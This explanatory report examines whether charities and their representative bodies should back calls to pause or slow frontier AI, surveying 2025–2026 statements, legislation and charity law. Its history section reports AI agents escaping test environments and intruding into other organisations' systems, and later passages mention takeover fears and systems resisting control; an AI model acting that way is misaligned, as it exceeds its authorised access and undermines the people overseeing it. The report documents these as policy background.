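# Should charities and their representative bodies take positions on halting or slowing generative AI development?

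## How charities came to be asked about a pause in AI development

Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and some heads of AI companies have called for halting or slowing the development of the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Campaigners want organisations as well as individuals to support these calls, so they have asked charities to join. A charity that agrees is taking a position, which here means stating publicly, in its own name, what governments or companies should do.

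A charity is an organisation set up only for purposes that the law recognises as charitable, such as relieving poverty or advancing education, and for the benefit of the public. In the United States the nearest equivalent is a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code. The trustees, who together make up the board, are legally responsible for running the charity, including what it says in public and how it spends its money. "Nonprofit" is a broader term that also includes campaign groups without charitable status, so a nonprofit's signature on an open letter does not prove that a charity could lawfully sign it.

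Charities also speak through representative bodies, membership organisations that put the sector's case to government. England has the National Council for Voluntary Organisations (NCVO) and ACEVO, whose members are charity chief executives. A request to sign is harder for such a body to answer, because its members may disagree about AI and few joined with AI in mind.

Generative AI systems produce text, images, code or actions from instructions, and include the chatbot a fundraiser uses to draft an appeal. Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time, which are built by a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most calls for a halt concern only frontier AI. It is hard to separate from everyday tools, however, because the same companies sell those tools and this year's frontier models will soon be ordinary.

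### Pause, moratorium and slowdown

People who call for a pause ask developers to stop work until a set date or until some condition is met. A moratorium is a stop that a public authority imposes until stated conditions are met, so the request goes to governments and the stop needs a legal basis. People who want a slowdown, which AI companies call "pacing", ask developers to continue at a reduced speed.

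Campaigners do not always distinguish between different end points for a pause. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), a petition to the European Union's institutions and member states, calls for a "temporary pause" on dangerous systems until their makers can prove to independent evaluators that the systems are safe. Further down, it ties the pause to the drafting of a global treaty, which could come years before or after that proof.

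Some campaigners want none of the three. ControlAI, a nonprofit, seeks a ban on superintelligence, its term for autonomous AI systems powerful enough to outcompete humanity and beyond human control. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, its head, Andrea Miotti, argued that reaching superintelligence more slowly would do nothing about the threat it poses, and that other AI development should continue.

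Calls for a moratorium also differ in what they would halt. More than 100 organisations in 15 European countries joined a campaign in November 2026 for a moratorium on new large data centres, according to TechRadar's *Europe-wide protests call to 'stop dirty data centers' following mounting opposition* (2026). They included Greenpeace UK and several local Friends of the Earth branches. The campaign was about energy bills, water, jobs and secrecy in planning, so a charity could support it without taking a view on whether frontier models are dangerous.

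### From the 2023 letter to the calls of September 2026

The first widely known request came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. A second open letter, in October 2025, called for a prohibition on superintelligence. According to Miotti, its signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Organisations took a more visible part in March 2026, when trade unions, faith groups and family foundations endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement on keeping humans in charge of AI.

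Campaigners gained concrete examples to cite in the summer of 2026, when AI companies disclosed intrusions into other organisations' systems that nobody had ordered. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation. Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its models had compromised the systems of three organisations. Meta reported a similar case. The incidents were not all alike. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) points out that Anthropic's account suggests that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the models with internet access, and that they had not set out to escape.

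The first to respond were staff at the companies. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would need, should one become necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down. Outside experts explained the request by saying that a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less careful rivals, so each wants a neutral party to verify that all of them are slowing down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

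In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, warned publicly that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance of that at more than 10 per cent within ten years. These are personal estimates, not based on any agreed method, and other specialists dispute them.

On 12 September Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, called for a slowdown in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to Ruwitch's report for the US broadcaster NPR, *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down*, Amodei argued that AI is advancing too fast for people to keep it safe, and that companies should let independent auditors work inside them. He wrote that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis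 Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him.

Their agreement committed them to little. *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026), an AFP report carried by Geo News, said that two days later the only concrete measure both Anthropic and OpenAI had adopted was admitting independent observers. Amodei proposed coordinating with rivals but excluding China, and he urged stricter controls on exports of advanced US chips to China. Critics saw self-interest. The entrepreneur Brian Roemmele called the essay a sales pitch ahead of Anthropic's expected share offering, and David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, pointed to the companies' exposure to lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Both motives are plausible, but they don't affect whether the warning is correct. OpenAI later went further. After Florida asked a court in September to restrain it,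 a spokesperson said the company had paused training of its most capable models until it had additional safeguards.

On 21 September, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Hindustan Times (2026) counted 22 national leaders behind it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and South Africa. The leaders asked companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and United Nations members to explore a new institution that could verify compliance. The statement is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. The Straits Times observed in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* that the leaders did not ask outright for a slowdown.

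In a joint statement dated 29 September, civil society organisations called for an immediate global moratorium on frontier AI. The number of supporters in the title of Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* includes both organisations and individual experts. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Nigerian press freedom group had joined the call, alongside members of IFEX, an international network for freedom of expression. Until then, charities had mostly watched technologists argue with one another, but now organisations much like themselves were asking governments to act.

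### How governments answered

President Trump refused, dismissing the warnings as "negative forces" the day after Amodei's essay and saying that the United States was ahead of China on AI and that he wanted to keep it there. He posted that month that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes the post alongside the British government's later alarm. China's foreign ministry replied to the company heads by warning against fearmongering and calling for open and inclusive development.

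The American refusal applied to the general pace of AI development, but the administration has been stricter in particular cases. According to Nolan, earlier in the summer export controls led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for several weeks, and officials' findings forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its models. By early December the White House's "SI Force", which handles superintelligence policy, had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

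In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 and 24 September. Their bills would prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. The House version, as described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold the department's head would adjust each year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one not yet released. A charity could presumably keep using a model already on the market, but its supplier could not improve it. Both bills went to committee. Also in September, the Senate blocked a narrower AI "kill switch" bill for which Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, had sought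 unanimous consent, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). One objection is enough to defeat such a request, so the result is weak evidence of how many senators opposed the bill.

In the elections of November 2026, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cited an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. A president can still veto a bill, and *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, by Wiblin, put the votes needed to override a veto at 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, that would require eleven Republican senators and about thirty Republican representatives.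 Wiblin, who wants strong legislation, thought those votes would be hard to win at the present level of concern.

Even so, lawmakers have begun to draft laws that could slow AI development. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared three frontier AI bills before Congress on 4 December and singled out the draft SAFE AI Act, which has sponsors from both parties. It would let the federal body that evaluates AI models limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

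In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage national security because it can displace or circumvent the human authorities. More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government said the bill was not the right approach. Ministers were nonetheless "exploring" narrower action on national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). The Commons set 13 November for the bill's second reading, its first full debate. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* cautioned that backbenchers'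 bills rarely become law. Members often use them to put pressure on a government.

By the end of November the government's tone had changed more than its policy. Burnham told a committee of MPs on 30 November that AI was approaching a "tipping point" at which systems might improve themselves without human direction. The government listed four guardrails (human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit) in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on them when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It did not propose a pause. The AI Security Institute, the government body whose advice informed the speech, described itself as "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, which also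 reported the warning.

### Nonprofits in court, and the charity sector's own question

On 12 November four American nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) lists the plaintiffs as Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI. They want a court order that bars the companies from further developing their most advanced models, and they rely on California's law against unfair business practices, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Their evidence includes the company heads' own statements about the danger. Hundreds of people marched for a pause in London that month with the campaign group Pause AI UK, which had drawn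 just over 300 to a similar march in February.

Most British charities have encountered AI as users. Ahead of the 2025 Budget, the Civil Society Group, an alliance of charity representative bodies, asked the government to help charities use more AI, through staff training and a fund to narrow the gap between large and small charities in adopting digital tools. Withers, a law firm, reported this request along with a submission in which a sector task force put the share of charities using AI at 76 per cent, up from 35 per cent in 2023. In October 2026 Charity Digital's *We asked you*, the first piece in a comment series for people who work in charities, asked them whether charities would benefit from an AI pause.

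## What a position can say, from silence to a call for a halt

People who support "an AI pause" want different things, so it is hard to give a useful yes or no on whether charities would benefit from one. One supporter may want companies to stop training larger models tomorrow, while another wants governments to be able to order a stop in a future emergency. A board can find out what it would be supporting by asking six questions about any text it receives: which AI systems the text covers, which activity would stop, who must act, what would start the stop, what would end it, and how anyone would check that companies had complied.

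### The six elements of a position

Drafters can define the systems by computing power, as the House bill to pause advanced AI does. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, recommends a computing threshold because it separates a small number of high-risk models from all other AI. As precedents, it cites the thresholds for reporting duties in the European Union's AI Act (10²⁵ computing operations) and a US measure (10²⁶). A threshold is easy to apply, but it measures the computing that went into a model, not the danger. The think tank acknowledges that the number has to keep falling as developers learn to get the same ability from less computing. Drafters can instead define systems by what they can do or what harm they might cause. That is closer to what people fear, but someone has to test a model to find out whether the definition covers it.

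Which activity a halt covers matters most to a charity that uses AI. Developers train a model, and customers then run it, which is called inference. A fundraiser who uses a chatbot needs only inference. A halt to training would leave the chatbot working, though it might stop improving. A halt to release would keep new models off the market, and a halt to sale could take away a tool the charity already pays for. The letter of March 2023 concerned only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI on A Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps*.

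The objections a charity hears will depend on whom it asks to act. If it asks companies to stop, critics will reply that any company that does will fall behind rivals that continue. If it asks one government to act, they will reply that developers abroad would carry on.

A halt can start immediately, on a set date, or when something happens, such as a model passing a particular test. It can end on a set date or when developers meet a condition. A condition guards against restarting too early, but somebody needs the authority to decide whether developers have met it. Otherwise, the halt could go on indefinitely, or companies could declare that they had met the condition.

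Checking compliance is the most technical element. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by members of a research group that considers a global pause feasible, proposes halting production of chips that can train new frontier models while allowing chips that can only run approved ones. Frontier models need specialised chips, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, supplies the advanced lithography machines used to make them. The researchers accept that someone training a small model on one computer might escape detection. But going well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and an evader would have to pass them all off as something else. The group thinks such a pause could last a decade or more. Its argument makes the technical side plausible, but the scheme needs the cooperation of governments that have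 so far refused to slow down.

### The joint statement of September 2026

In the joint statement, whose text Media Rights Agenda published, the signatories define frontier AI as "advanced or autonomous" models with "the potential to cause severe or widespread harm". They give no computing threshold and name no models. The definition is broad, since an advanced model need not be autonomous to meet it. The signatories list mass fraud among the harms that AI is already enabling, so a popular chatbot that helps fraudsters write convincing messages could arguably count. Before signing, a charity should decide whether it thinks its own tools are frontier AI.

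The signatories make separate demands of governments, companies and investors:

- Governments should impose the moratorium on the development, financing and sale of frontier models, and begin negotiating a binding international agreement.
- Companies should immediately cease developing, deploying and selling these models, and cooperate fully with independent regulators and assessors.
- Investors should pause financing, disclose how much they have at stake, and press the companies they own to stop.

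The opening call and the demand on companies both list deployment, which means putting a model into use, but the demand on governments does not. This may be a drafting slip, but it leaves a signatory unable to tell from the text whether governments should forbid companies to run models that are already in service. The demand on companies is plain enough and, taken literally, would end the supply of any current product that counts as frontier AI. A charity that signs while paying for such a product should expect a journalist to ask about it.

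The moratorium would start at once and last until five conditions held. First, independent assessors would have to certify advanced and autonomous models before release, against internationally agreed standards for safety and human rights, and certification would require effective ways to contain a model and shut it down. Second, companies would have to disclose their spending on AI development and on safety, together with serious incidents, known risks, failed tests and what they did in response. Third, companies would have a legal duty to prevent harm to people and the environment, from their suppliers to their users, and they and their executives would face civil and criminal liability. Fourth, governments would have to prohibit systems with capabilities that nobody can reliably control. This would include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, where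 it could outrun people's ability to contain it. Fifth, AI in critical sectors, including health and finance, would have to be under strict control. This last condition refers to AI in general, so a health charity that uses ordinary software should read it closely.

These conditions would take very different lengths of time to meet. A parliament could require disclosure fairly soon, but international certification standards need agreement among governments, and the United States has refused to slow down. A careful company could do everything in its power and still wait years for governments to act. The demands don't specify who would declare the conditions met, and they include no way to catch a company that keeps training in secret, since regulators' access to systems is meant for certifying models before release. A signatory therefore has to defend a halt that could last a long time and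 that nobody can yet enforce. It should be ready to reply that campaigners usually set a goal and leave negotiators to settle how to achieve it.

The signatories describe themselves as working on digital rights, labour rights, corporate accountability, gender and racial justice, education, environmental justice and civil liberties. These are mostly campaigning fields, and the signatories do not mention social care, housing or food aid, though service charities may still have signed. They also state that they have "consistently documented these harms" and called for binding regulation. That is probably true of a press freedom group, but a hospice could not support that claim about its own record, so it might do better to publish its own statement even if it agreed with every demand.

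### Five other statements

Charities can't sign "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 statement, because it is for employees of AI companies. They can support it from outside, as the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI do, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) counts 1,386 signatories. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* explains that they asked for the tools to slow AI development because they worry that automated AI research could accelerate it beyond human understanding or control. The request doesn't specify who would decide when to use the tools. OpenAI responded that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", so a company can support building the tools without ever agreeing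 to use them.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is stricter, though narrower in scope. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, not to be lifted before there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in" (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter 65*). The Nation Thailand reported it as a call for a pause (*Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI*, 2025). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures (The Decoder, *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*). A charity that signs cannot rely on his reading, because the text uses the word "prohibition". It would also need a view on how to measure scientific consensus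 and public support.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to agree on absolute limits on what people may use AI for and how AI systems may behave. Unlike a pause, a red line is permanent, but it allows everything it does not forbid to continue. The organisers, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, give examples such as bans on AI control of nuclear launches and on developing systems that nobody can shut down immediately if people lose control of them. They endorse no specific line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats, which probably explains the range of organisations that signed. These include the campaign group PauseAI, the Chinese AI developer Z.ai, the British think tank Demos and NTEN, a US membership network for people who work with technology in nonprofits.

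The red lines campaign gave governments until the end of 2026 to reach an agreement. When it began in September 2025, Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* counted more than 200 signatories and predicted that turning words into action would be hard. The list has since grown to over 300 prominent figures and more than 90 organisations. The organisers also report contact with diplomats from over twenty countries and six workshops, which repeatedly raised the same six dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. But governments have not reached the agreement. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarised a commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr were still urging medium-sized powers, at the end of October, to establish red lines,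 looking towards a summit in Geneva in June 2027. By then more than 30 political leaders had endorsed the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models, but they set no red lines in it and, as Hindustan Times noted, left governments to negotiate the capability thresholds that would trigger intervention. A charity that signs the red lines call now is endorsing a deadline that governments look certain to miss.

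*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 is notable mainly for the range of its endorsers, who include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and Common Cause, as well as Pause AI and ControlAI. These groups can share the aim of keeping humans in charge of AI without agreeing on whether anyone should stop building it, so endorsement is weak evidence of support for a halt.

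The Team Human campaign, led by video creators, asks people to sign a two-sentence statement on its website, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*. The second sentence calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Elsewhere on the site, the organisers go further and say they want governments to track AI chips as they track nuclear ingredients, create a watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and allow no AI smarter than humans until scientists agree it is safe and the public consents. The form asks for a first name, last name and postcode, so it suits individuals, and a charity would more likely be asked to promote it than to sign it. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, is to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) adds that the creators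 were not paid for joining, but that the center separately sponsors videos on AI safety. The article also warns that the creators' 300 million combined subscriptions should not be read as 300 million people, let alone as signatures.

| Statement | Who supports it | What they ask for | What a charity that backs it must defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 1,386 employees of AI companies, by Pielemeier's count | US support for an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development | That a slowdown may become necessary, and that the tools are worth building before anyone agrees when to use them |
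| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | More than 50,000 people, according to Center for AI Safety | A prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support | That developers should have to show safety first, and that somebody can judge both conditions |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | Over 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations | An international agreement on absolute limits by the end of 2026 | That some uses or behaviours of AI are never acceptable, and which ones |
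| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, March 2026 | Unions, faith groups, child safety and civic organisations | Humans in charge of AI | What "in charge" means in its own field, and its place on a list with Pause AI and ControlAI |
| Team Human statement, 2026 | Video creators and members of the public | A global slowdown through international agreements | That AI is outrunning control, and that rival states can agree to slow down |

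### Turning vague wording into a precise request

The most general texts are easy to sign but hard to explain afterwards. Ekō's *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026) is a petition with a target of one million signatures. It calls on governments and technology companies to "protect human dignity, creativity, work and relationships" and to hold powerful AI companies accountable. The text does not specify any system or activity, or the point at which anything would start or stop. This may be deliberate, since a general text gives a million people less to disagree with. But a charity that signed could not tell a minister what would satisfy it. It would also be associated with the campaigners' claim that companies explicitly design some AI systems to resist being stopped. The organisers of the red lines call are more cautious and refer to research in which systems showed resistance to control, which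 does not mean that companies designed them to resist.

A charity that wanted a halt could cover all six elements in a short paragraph:

> We ask the UK government to ban the training of any AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations from 1 January 2028. A developer may resume training when a public licensing body has certified that the developer can contain the model and shut it down. Developers should report large training runs in advance, and inspectors should have access to their data centres. The ban should not affect models already on sale.

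This version is easier to attack. Critics will ask why the line is at 10²⁶, and what use a British prohibition is if companies can train their models in another country. Before signing, the board can prepare its answers or change the text to ask Britain to seek an agreement with other governments first. The vague version would draw the same objections, but only after the charity had signed.

### Narrower options, including silence

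A charity that has no view on frontier AI as a whole can still call for a halt to one use of AI. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) calls on companies and states to stop providing AI for the military kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. A children's charity could ask companies to withdraw companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, from under-18s until each product has passed a child-rights assessment. A welfare rights charity could ask the government to stop using AI to decide benefit claims until every claimant can get reasons and a human review. The charity has to defend its evidence of harm from that one use, some of which may be in its own case files. It must also explain why rules would not be enough and what the halt would cover, for example whether a homework tutor that chats about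 a child's day counts as a companion.

The European campaign for a moratorium on new data centres rests on local and environmental evidence. An organisation that supports it has to defend claims about electricity, water and jobs, and say what a developer would have to do to win approval. It should be careful about presenting the moratorium as a way to make AI safer, because companies could keep training models in existing centres or build in countries without a moratorium. Data centres also run services that have nothing to do with AI, including many that charities use, so the organisation needs to say whether the moratorium covers all new centres.

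Many organisations want safeguards while development continues. In July 2026 Amnesty International and Save the Children, a large service charity, joined more than 50 organisations and experts in a statement asking governments for ten measures to make AI safe for children. The 5Rights Foundation coordinated the statement. In October about 400 scientists asked for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). They also want developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first. A company could hardly sell a disconnected model online, so this safeguard would in practice delay release and come close to a pause.

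Pielemeier, who directs the Global Network Initiative, compared "Pacing the Frontier" with three letters on human rights and independent evaluation, one of which his organisation helped issue. He found that all four sets of signatories consider independent oversight essential, though few people signed more than one letter. A charity can therefore support independent oversight without deciding whether it wants a pause. But it must then defend the belief that safeguards can take effect while companies continue at their present speed, and it should know what it would say if the safeguards came too late.

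Some organisations ask only for a say in the decision. In ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), civil society groups welcomed the new AI commission of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, and asked for meaningful participation. A charity could ask its government to convene a citizens' assembly on whether and how AI development should continue. It would have to defend the claim that the people it serves can contribute something experts cannot, and it would need the staff time to take part if the government agreed. Critics who want a halt will object that companies will keep training models during the discussions. A charity can meet that objection by asking for a deadline by which the government must respond to the assembly's recommendations.

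Opposing a halt is also a position, and it carries the same burden of proof. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology commissioner, said in October that the AI Act is sufficient to deal with the risks of rogue AI. A charity that agreed with her would have to defend that claim. One that opposed a halt because the people it serves depend on AI tools would have to show that the proposal would take those tools away, which many proposals would not do.

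A board can also decide to say nothing. Supporters may mistake a decision not to sign a statement for opposition to it, so the board needs a reason it would be willing to give if asked. It might have no relevant evidence, its members might disagree, or it might judge that its limited time with ministers is better spent on something else. A board with one of these reasons has to defend its priorities but need not forecast what AI will do. It should also be able to say what would make it reconsider, such as a bill that would affect the people it serves or harm from AI appearing in its own casework.

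## What charity law allows

In general, a charity in England and Wales or the United States may lawfully call for a pause in AI development if it has good reason to think that the call will further its own charitable purposes. In England and Wales, the hard part is usually showing how AI development relates to the charity. An American charity has to watch how much it spends on influencing legislation. Charities in both places need to take extra care near an election.

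### The steps in England and Wales

The rules are in the Charity Commission's *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities* (CC9), last updated in November 2022. Trustees should first check whom the statement addresses. The Commission uses "political activity" to mean trying to secure or oppose a change in the law, or in the policy or decisions of public bodies, in Britain or abroad. Public bodies include the United Nations and the European Union, but not private companies. A charity that asks Google to stop training larger models is therefore campaigning, while one that asks ministers to make Google stop is engaging in political activity. The joint statement of September 2026 makes both requests, so a charity that signs it should follow the rules for political activity.

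In either case the campaign must further the purposes in the charity's governing document, and trustees need reasonable grounds to expect that it will do so well enough to justify the time and money. The Charity Commission warns them to be ready for critics who say the change they wanted was never likely to happen. A campaign for a global moratorium is open to this criticism because the United States has in effect already refused one. But the Commission accepts that a campaign can succeed by raising public awareness even if the law stays the same. A board could choose a more modest objective, such as persuading a committee of MPs to examine the risk to the people the charity serves.

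The link to the charity's purposes must also be close. In CC9 the Commission describes a charity for establishing young people in life that paid for a newspaper advertisement for an anti-war demonstration. War affects young people, but the Commission considered the advertisement a breach of trust because it was too distantly connected with the charity's purpose. A board that reasons "AI could kill everyone, and everyone includes our beneficiaries" is open to the same objection. Supporters of a pause would answer, correctly, that no charity can achieve anything if the people it serves are dead. But that argument would let every charity campaign on every grave danger, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's decision. A board that relies on it alone is taking a legal risk.

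The Charity Commission took a similar position on the EU membership referendum. In guidance it has since withdrawn, it described the aims and impact of the vote as "clearly wider than the objects of a charity" and expected charities to take part only by exception. The guidance still suggests how the regulator may react to a national question that affects every charity a little.

Political activity also must not become a charity's "continuing and sole activity". A hospice that signs one letter is nowhere near that limit. The Commission allows a charity to put all its resources into political activity for a period, and gives the example of a village preservation charity fighting a large development. The trustees don't know how long the fight will last, but they review it regularly. A campaign with no realistic end date can start to look like the reason the charity exists. The moratorium in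 the joint statement could take decades to achieve, so a charity that campaigns for it should set dates for deciding whether to carry on.

Charities must also stay independent of political parties. They may support a policy that a party supports, or a bill such as Labour MP Alex Sobel's on superintelligence, but they should give their own reasons and be willing to brief MPs from other parties. Before the May 2026 elections, the Charity Commission reminded trustees in *Charities and campaigning* (2026) that they may criticise a party's policies but may never promote or criticise the party itself or a candidate.

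Other rules govern how a charity campaigns. Its material may be emotive, but its claims must be accurate and rest on good evidence. It can buy a newspaper advertisement calling for a pause, but probably not a television or radio one, because the Communications Act 2003 bans broadcast advertising that aims to influence opinion on matters of public controversy. It may join a coalition that includes non-charities if its money pays only for work within its own purposes. It might have to leave if the coalition moved from asking for safety tests to demanding a total ban.

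Trustees who make an honest mistake about political activity can usually expect advice from the Charity Commission. The Commission says trustees who deliberately misuse substantial funds for improper political activity may have to repay the money. It will not generally step in just because a complainant disagrees with a charity's stance.

### Why a charity cannot exist to change the law

The courts drew the distinction between a charity's purposes and its methods. In *Bowman v Secular Society* (1917), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld a legacy to a society that promoted secularism. One of the judges, Lord Parker, explained why a trust for political objects is not charitable. He reasoned that anyone is free to press for a change in the law, but a charity must benefit the public, and a court cannot judge whether a proposed change would do so.

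In 1947 the House of Lords ruled that the National Anti-Vivisection Society, which wanted to end experiments on animals, could not be a charity because it could achieve its aim only through new legislation. The judges also thought that ending the experiments might harm the public by holding back medical research. A pause in AI development raises much the same conflict, since it might prevent serious harm but also delay useful research.

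*McGovern v Attorney-General* (1982) concerned a trust that Amnesty International had set up for the parts of its work it believed were charitable. The trust's aims included securing the release of prisoners of conscience and ending torture. Mr Justice Slade refused it charitable status because it could succeed only if governments changed their laws, policies or decisions. He added that an English court could not judge how such changes would affect people in foreign countries, and that trying to do so might damage Britain's relations with those countries. But he also accepted that a trust whose purposes are all charitable may use political means to pursue them, and charities rely on that part of the judgment when they lobby.

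The law has become less restrictive since then, and promoting human rights is now a charitable purpose, but the principle still applies. In CC9, the Charity Commission says it would refuse to register an organisation set up to oppose an airport runway, but that an environmental charity could campaign on airports as part of its work. By the same reasoning, an organisation set up to obtain a moratorium on frontier AI could not register as a charity. Its founders could instead form a non-profit company without charitable status, and existing charities could work alongside it.

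### Three charities and the same request

Suppose a children's charity, a medical research charity and an animal shelter are all asked to support a pause in training frontier models.

A charity that exists to protect children from abuse and neglect could easily justify asking companies to withdraw a product that people use to make sexual images of children. To support a general pause in AI development, its trustees would need to explain how more capable models would add to the harm, and why a pause would protect children better than rules on particular products. If they had reasonable grounds for both, supporting a pause would be lawful. A charity set up to teach children to swim would struggle to show that a pause served its purpose.

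The medical research charity exists to find treatments for a disease, and its scientists may use AI to search for drugs, so the trustees might lawfully oppose a pause or ask for an exemption for scientific models. A charity for research into infectious diseases might support a pause if it had evidence that new models would make dangerous pathogens easier to produce. The Commission would look at whether each position had a real connection with the charity's purposes and whether the trustees had reached it properly, without having to decide which charity was right about AI.

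The animal shelter would have the most trouble. The Charity Commission's shorter guide, *Political activity and campaigning by charities*, gives the example of an animal sanctuary, which could not campaign for human rights overseas however worthwhile its trustees thought the cause. Campaigning for a pause in AI development to protect humanity would be just as far from the shelter's purpose of rehoming stray dogs. But CC9 also lets charities comment on issues that affect how they carry out their work. If fraudsters were using AI to create fake rescue appeals and taking the shelter's donations, the shelter could ask the government or the AI companies to act.

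A representative body that is itself a charity has slightly more freedom to take positions, because the Charity Commission allows charities to speak on matters relevant to the wellbeing of the charitable sector. That would plainly cover charities' access to AI tools, but the risk of human extinction is harder to describe as a sector issue.

### When UK election rules apply

Charities sometimes have to follow electoral law as well. The Charity Commission's *Charity campaigning in a general election period* explains that this law covers certain spending in the 12 months before a general election. The next election is due by August 2029, but the prime minister can call it earlier, so the 12-month period may begin before anyone knows the election date.

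The rules apply to "non-party campaigners", organisations that campaign in elections without putting up candidates. Their spending counts only if the activity involves the public and passes a "purpose test". An activity passes if people could reasonably regard it as intended to influence how voters choose between parties or types of candidate, such as those who support a particular policy. Withers' *Electoral Commission publishes new guidance for non-party campaigners* quotes the elections regulator's view that a charity which follows charity law is unlikely to meet the test in most circumstances. Asking the government for a pause would not normally meet it, but a web page showing voters which candidates had promised to ban superintelligence might. The Charity Commission's *Charities, elections and referendums* warns that material of this sort can require a charity to register even if it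 complies with CC9.

For activity that does count, the main thresholds are:

- **£700.** Above this, the laws on spending and donations apply, according to the UK government's draft code of practice.
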